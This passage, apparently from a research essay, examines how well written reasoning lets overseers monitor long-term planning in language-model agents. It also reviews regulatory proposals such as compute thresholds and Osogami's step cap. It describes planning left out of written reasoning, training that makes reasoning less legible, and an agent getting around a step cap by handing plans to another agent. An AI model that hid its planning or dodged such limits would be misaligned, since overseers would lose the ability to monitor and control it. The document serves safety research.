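They also assumed that nobody tells the language model that its output controls an agent. This assumption no longer fits products like Codex, whose prompt begins with instructions and a list of tools. Users also can't read everything that an agent carries over. Codex returns earlier reasoning in encrypted form, and several developers show only summaries.

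Xu, Jettkant and Ruis offer experimental support for monitoring, because the models in their star-graph tests could work out only a few steps without writing. They distinguish a model that must write out its reasoning to succeed from one that merely tends to. Further training could remove a mere tendency, but an overseer has a better chance of finding the plan in the text if the model has to write it out. They cite Emmons and others (2025), who suggest that written reasoning usually reflects the model's real reasoning when the task can't be done without it.

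They call this a safety margin, though they don't rule out deeper hidden planning and leave open whether similar limits apply to other kinds of reasoning. Star graphs exclude learned knowledge, so a harmful plan that relies on familiar patterns might need far less text than a star graph of the same depth.

Chen and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not determine its choice. When their models played four-in-a-row, they wrote down later moves but mostly chose as if they hadn't. The researchers conclude that oversight based on written reasoning alone may miss what produces the behaviour.

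Judging by the four-in-a-row result, a monitor that looks for long-term plans in written reasoning would mainly raise false alarms, because the models wrote about looking further ahead than their moves reflected. The monitor would miss a plan if a choice depended on distant consequences that the text never mentioned. The star graphs show that this can happen over a few steps, and learned knowledge can cover much longer periods. Reading the four-in-a-row reasoning would still have told an overseer something about the decision, since removing the analysis of the chosen move often changed the choice.

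A thinking cap can work against this kind of monitoring. Under a tight cap, an agent may fail to make the plan, as the developer intended, or it may still make the plan but not write down the part an overseer needs to read. Training under a limit is riskier. Paglieri and colleagues tried penalizing planning tokens, which removed text without reducing ability much. Doing the same to a coding agent could make its reasoning harder to read while leaving it just as capable.

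Chen and colleagues propose rewarding models for using the later steps they write down, which they think would make the reasoning more useful and easier to monitor. This training would also lengthen the agent's effective horizon. If they are right, a developer may have to choose between an agent that plans less far ahead and one whose planning is easier to monitor.

### Rules for long-term planning agents

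Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and resist human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this.

A capped language-model agent would probably still count as dangerously capable under Cohen and colleagues' proposal if its underlying model was capable enough. Osogami (2025) reports in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that they would treat a system as dangerously capable if its training used enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities. The only specific measure they suggest is the amount of computation used in training, which a cap on the running agent doesn't change. Ignoring the cap seems sensible for a rule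 about building agents, because whoever has the model can remove the cap. A good test result for the capped agent is also poor evidence about the same model without the cap.

Osogami proposes something close to a legal step cap, a limit on the number of actions an agent may take on its own. In the simplest version, regulators allow runs of *T* actions only once they know that runs of up to *T* − 1 actions have very low risk. For example, if experience shows that runs of 99 actions are very safe, agents may go on to 100. The rule doesn't require anyone to know how far ahead the agent plans. Osogami prefers to limit actions rather than their effects on the world because an agent can observe its own actions more easily than anyone can measure those effects.

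He rejects limits on an agent's computation during a run, partly because it is hard to say where one run ends. An agent may store the results of one run and use them in another, and a different agent may retrieve them without knowing where they came from. A thinking budget that resets every turn has the same problem, and his own rule could too, if an agent uses its hundredth action to leave a plan for another agent whose count starts again from one.

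His rule also depends on what counts as an action. He assumes that each action is harmless by itself in normal circumstances, because developers can identify and exclude the harmful ones. That is plausible for an agent with a short list of permitted actions, such as answering a question or booking a room. It is much less plausible for a coding agent, because a script of a thousand commands would count as one action if a regulator counted tool calls.
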